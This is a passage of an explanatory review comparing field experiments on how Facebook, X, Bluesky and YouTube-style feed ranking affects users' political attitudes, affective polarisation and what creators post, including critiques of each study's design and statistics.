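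A rough calculation shows how much the drop could change the result. Suppose that ten of every 100 posts in the chronological feed are untrustworthy, so the ranked feed has 5.9, or 41% fewer. Undoing a 24% drop raises that to about 7.8, or 22% fewer than the chronological feed. This probably overstates the correction, because the drop covers only the later part of the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with two or more reports against them. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election misinformation could also have affected their estimate.

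Guess and colleagues do warn that their results might have been different if they had compared the existing ranking with another feed. That warning doesn't address Bagchi and colleagues' objection, which is that the existing ranking changed during the study.

The dispute weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes. In the original figures, the share of untrustworthy content was about 69% higher for people with chronological feeds than for the control group, yet their attitudes did not measurably change, so a smaller difference probably would not have changed them either. But the emergency measures may have altered the feed in other ways, and Meta has not published the timing and effects of most of them. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment ran on the same dates, but both of its groups used the ranked feed, so the changes presumably affected both.

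### Turning X's ranking on and off

A third experiment did not need the company's help, because in 2023 X let users choose between the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid active American users to use only one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the study.

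Before the experiment, 76% of them used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. This let the researchers measure both the effect of switching the ranking on for people who started on the chronological feed and the effect of switching it off for people who started on the ranked feed.

The table gives the results for all four groups. The policy priorities column shows the average share of a participant's priorities that Republicans tend to consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other columns show percentages of people.

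| Feed before → during the study | Republican priorities | Calls Trump investigations unacceptable | No positive view of Zelensky | Follows a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8 | 19.6 | 33.4 | 8.0 |
| Chronological → ranked | 42.5 | 25.2 | 40.9 | 11.7 |
| Ranked → ranked | 43.3 | 23.4 | 41.0 | 9.8 |
| Ranked → chronological | 44.3 | 22.4 | 40.2 | 10.0 |

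Switching the ranking on moved policy priorities by 4.7 points and views of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump by 5.5 points, both in a conservative direction. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.7 to 8.7 points and 0.8 to 10.2 points, because only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed. An index combining all the questions about policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations in the same direction. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these measures, although that part of the study had 3,759 people, enough to detect a reversal of the same size on the index.

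Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with. Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats.

### Accounts that stay

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what people do while the ranking is on. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. The ranked feed had more posts from political activists than the chronological feed (27.3% against 21.5%) and fewer from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). It also had more conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%).

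People whom the researchers switched to the ranked feed began to follow some of the accounts it showed them, especially those of conservative activists. In their *chronological* feeds, about 24 of every 100 posts then came from conservative accounts, compared with 15 for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Those posts would still be there if they switched back. People who switched the ranking off kept the accounts they already followed, so the posts they cared about most may hardly have changed.

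This is real-world evidence for the effect in the Knight Institute's simulation, where accounts that the ranking had once boosted kept appearing in chronological feeds. It also offers a reason for Guess and colleagues' result, since moving people from ranked to chronological feeds in 2020 did not remove the friends, Pages and groups that Facebook had recommended to them in earlier years.

The explanation has weak points. The researchers could collect lists of followed accounts for fewer than half of the participants. Switching the ranking on raised the share who followed a conservative account by only 3.7 percentage points. That increase is unlikely to explain a 5.5-point shift in opinion by itself, so reading the ranked feed must also have had an effect. Long-term users of the ranked feed were only slightly more likely to follow a conservative account than people who stayed on the chronological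 feed (9.8% against 8.0%).

The two starting groups had also chosen their own feeds. Those on the chronological feed were older, whiter, better educated and more interested in hard news. Reweighting the data to match the groups on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. The ranked feed was also the default, so many people on the chronological feed must have used it before. If exposure always had lasting effects, these people should already have shown them. Perhaps the effects had faded, or the ranking had changed since these people left, or they left because they disliked what it showed them.

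### Past exposure in a user model

If the explanation is right, a user model needs more than the current feed. Consider three models of someone who has used the ranked feed for years and now switches to the chronological one:

- The first model knows only the current feed and the person's fixed tastes. Fitted to the people who switched the ranking on, it predicts that switching it off will bring views of the Trump investigations down by about 5.5 points. The measured fall was 1.0 point, which was not distinguishable from zero.
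- The second model also knows which accounts the person follows. It can predict that little will change, but it treats the accounts as the person's own taste. It will therefore assume that the person would have followed the same accounts under any recommender.
- The third model also knows, or estimates, what earlier feeds showed the person. It can say how many of those accounts the person would probably have found anyway.

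The third model is P(action | history, current exposure, past exposure). Past exposure, like current exposure, matters much less for predicting behaviour under the same recommender than for working out how much of a person's history the recommender caused.

The academic simulations have the same gap. Guidotti and colleagues give each author an infosphere for one year and take earlier papers and co-authors as given. If a scholarly search service helped an author find those co-authors a decade ago, its influence becomes part of the author's history and looks like the author's own taste.

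### Taking hostile posts out

The Facebook experiments changed the order of posts or the political leanings of their sources. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead targeted posts by their content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

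The researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024, all Democrats or Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed, and a language model scored the political posts for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile and made up about 10.6% of what people saw.

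The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds, and that group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In another, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds that agreed with the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The main outcome was a "feeling thermometer" on which people rated the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

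People who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. In short surveys inside the feed, the first group reported about five points less anger out of 100, and the second about five points more. Surveys after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions. Time on the site, likes, reposts and new posts did not change significantly.

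The two changes in warmth are about equal in size, although one group lost about 15 hostile posts a day and the other gained about four, by a rough calculation from the average of 158 posts participants viewed daily. Each added post may have had more effect because the added posts all came from the participant's own side. The estimates are also uncertain, with confidence intervals that run from almost zero to more than four degrees. The researchers asked about warmth the day after the experiment ended, so the study does not show how long the change lasts.

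*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, run on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. A browser extension gave 9,386 desktop users either the platforms' normal rankings or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. Three of these came from a competition among researchers. Some alternatives moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, others replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes, and one inserted news from 95 credible sources.

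Across all five, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. The researchers estimate that this reverses about two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarisation in the United States. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly those shown the news or the stereotype-challenging posts.

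The effect on polarisation is small, and the statistical evidence for it is not strong. It passed the usual 5% threshold, but it was one of ten outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one of ten independent outcomes passing. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. But all five rankings moved the index in the same direction, and the effect is similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found with a different method.

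### Feeds and sites that researchers built

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders create feeds that its users can choose. William Brady of Northwestern University and co-authors used this to test three feeds on 2,000 American users for eight weeks around the 2024 election (*Nature*, 2026). One feed was chronological. The second ranked posts by predicted engagement to imitate the large platforms. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters.

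The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% is presumably for outrage.

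People with the engagement feed came to believe that their network was more hostile to the other party. They also thought it was less tolerant of toxic posts than it really was. Brady suggests that toxic posts attract public criticism, which makes disapproval look more common. The posting, liking and sharing of people with the engagement feed did not change significantly. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed.

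The two university accounts describe the diversified feed differently. Kellogg Insight reports that the researchers only reduced the influence of certain accounts, and that toxic posts fell without any instruction to moderate content. According to the Northwestern release, the design also lowered the probability of toxic posts and raised the chance of constructive dialogue. If the release is right, the researchers built part of the fall in toxicity into the feed, so the fall is weaker evidence that a few extreme users are to blame. Bluesky's users also lean left.

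In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and offered real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they changed the recommendations to simulate a filter bubble or a "rabbit hole", in which suggestions become steadily more extreme. Participants chose what to watch and then answered questions about their views. They watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania. The slanted recommendations had little effect on their political opinions.

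This experiment tested an increase in one-sided content, which the Facebook studies avoided for ethical reasons. It also complements Hosseinmardi and colleagues' counterfactual bots, which measured what YouTube suggests but not whether the suggestions persuade anyone. But 23 minutes on an unfamiliar site is very different from years of watching YouTube.

### Eight comparisons

The table lists what each experiment compared. Studies that seem to disagree about "the algorithm" often changed different things.

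| Study | Usual or comparison feed | New feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked | Chronological | None measurable |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Ranked | Ranked, with a third less from like-minded sources | None measurable |
| Gauthier and colleagues, on | Chronological | Ranked | More conservative on policy and news |
| Gauthier and colleagues, off | Ranked | Chronological | None measurable |
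| Piccardi and colleagues | Ranked | Reranked, with fewer or more hostile posts | Warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Ranked | Five rerankings | Slightly less polarised |
| Bluesky experiment | Chronological | Ranked by engagement | More perceived hostility |
| Liu and colleagues | Less slanted suggestions | Slanted suggestions | Little |

Guess and colleagues got a null result when they moved Facebook users from a ranked feed to a chronological one, which agrees with the half of the X experiment that made the same change. Their study can't be compared with the other half, because it didn't move anyone from a chronological feed to a ranked one.

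Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook study and Piccardi and colleagues' X study both kept a ranked feed and measured affective polarisation, so their results are harder to reconcile. The difference probably comes from what each study changed in the feed. Sample size does not explain it, since the Facebook study was far larger. Treated Facebook users saw about one fewer uncivil post a day, while treated X users saw about 15 fewer hostile ones, although the two studies defined these differently. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly distinguishes between changing how much people see of one side's content, which often does little, and targeting animosity, which has a measurable effect.

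Political posts made up 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed in 2020, but about half of the feed in Gauthier and colleagues' data from X, so the same change in ranking affects much more political content on X.

Milli and colleagues found more anger and hostility in Twitter's ranked feed than in a chronological one, and Piccardi and colleagues found that a week of extra hostility made people colder towards the other party. These findings suggest that seven weeks on X's ranked feed would increase affective polarisation, but Gauthier and colleagues found no sign of an increase. The ranking may add less hostility than Piccardi and colleagues' extension did, or people's feelings may return to their earlier level as they get used to a feed. None of the experiments tests these explanations against each other.

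### Years, friends and shared feeds

All these studies assign individual people to feeds and follow them for between 23 minutes and six months. Nyhan and colleagues say their design cannot capture the effects of earlier Facebook use or effects that build up over years. Their results were no different for people who had joined Facebook earlier, which is mild evidence against a large cumulative effect. But nearly everyone in the study had already used the site for some time, and the experiment could not undo any effects of that use.

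Stray and colleagues argue that six months is probably long enough, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new ranking in about three. But that three-month estimate is for people's use of a platform. Their political opinions may change more slowly, especially if those opinions depend on which accounts they come to follow.

Experiments that assign individuals to different feeds also miss effects that pass between people. Suppose a treated user sees fewer hostile posts and therefore shares fewer. Her friends in the control group then see fewer too, and if they also become a little warmer towards the other party, the gap between the groups shrinks. The experiment would then underestimate the effect of giving everyone the new feed. Stray and colleagues expect experiments to usually err in this direction, since less polarised people tend to share less polarising content, but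 their design cannot measure this. In an experiment with a few thousand people on a platform with millions, most participants' friends are in neither group.

The ranker also links people to one another, because it learns from everybody's clicks. A planned trial on the AEA RCT Registry, a register of experiments in economics, would address this by assigning each user of a trending-news feed to one of nine separate "worlds" for the whole trial. Each world would use one of three ranking rules. If each world's ranking learns only from its own users, the feedback loop between clicks and rankings can develop separately in each. Any differences in top stories between worlds with the same rule would then show how much depends on early luck.

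### What people learn to post

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that the usual experiments overlook how ranking changes what people post. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. Ranking could therefore have weak short-term effects on readers' opinions but serious effects on what there is to read.

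An ordinary experiment would miss part of ranking's effect. Suppose that 10% of posts would be angry in a world without ranking. Creators have learned that angry posts spread further, so 20% of their posts are now angry, and the ranker raises that share to 40% of the feed. When researchers move someone to a chronological feed, the share of angry posts falls from 40% to 20%, so they estimate the effect of ranking at 20 points. The full effect is 30 points, but the experiment misses the 10 points that come from creators posting more angry content, because those posts appear in the chronological feed too.

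Clementson's article is a commentary and presents no new data. The first step in its argument, that ranking gives some messages a larger audience, is well supported. The Bluesky experiment showed it for outrage and political posts, and Gauthier and colleagues showed it for activists on X.

There is less evidence for the second step, that creators respond. Stray and colleagues cite earlier work that observed creators changing their behaviour after ranking changed, and think this may matter more than the effects through friends. Munger, a political scientist who has written about the Meta studies, argues from his own model of supply and demand that the audience's influence on producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

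Neither Piccardi and colleagues nor the Bluesky team found a significant change in what participants posted. These results don't rule out this step, because the researchers changed what participants saw, not how the platforms distributed what they wrote. Someone in the calmer feed who posted something angry would still have reached as many people as before, and so had no new reason to stop. The samples also contained mostly ordinary users. Brady's team found that hardly any of their participants engaged with toxic content and that small groups at the fringes produce and spread most of it. A change in the habits of a few hundred prolific posters could alter millions of feeds without showing up in a random sample of 2,000 users.

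There is hardly any experimental evidence for the third step, a change in the overall supply. To test it, a platform would have to randomly vary how widely it distributes different creators' posts, then follow what those creators write over months. The nine-world trial would not test this step if the same publishers supply all nine worlds, because each publisher would be responding to a mixture of the three ranking rules.
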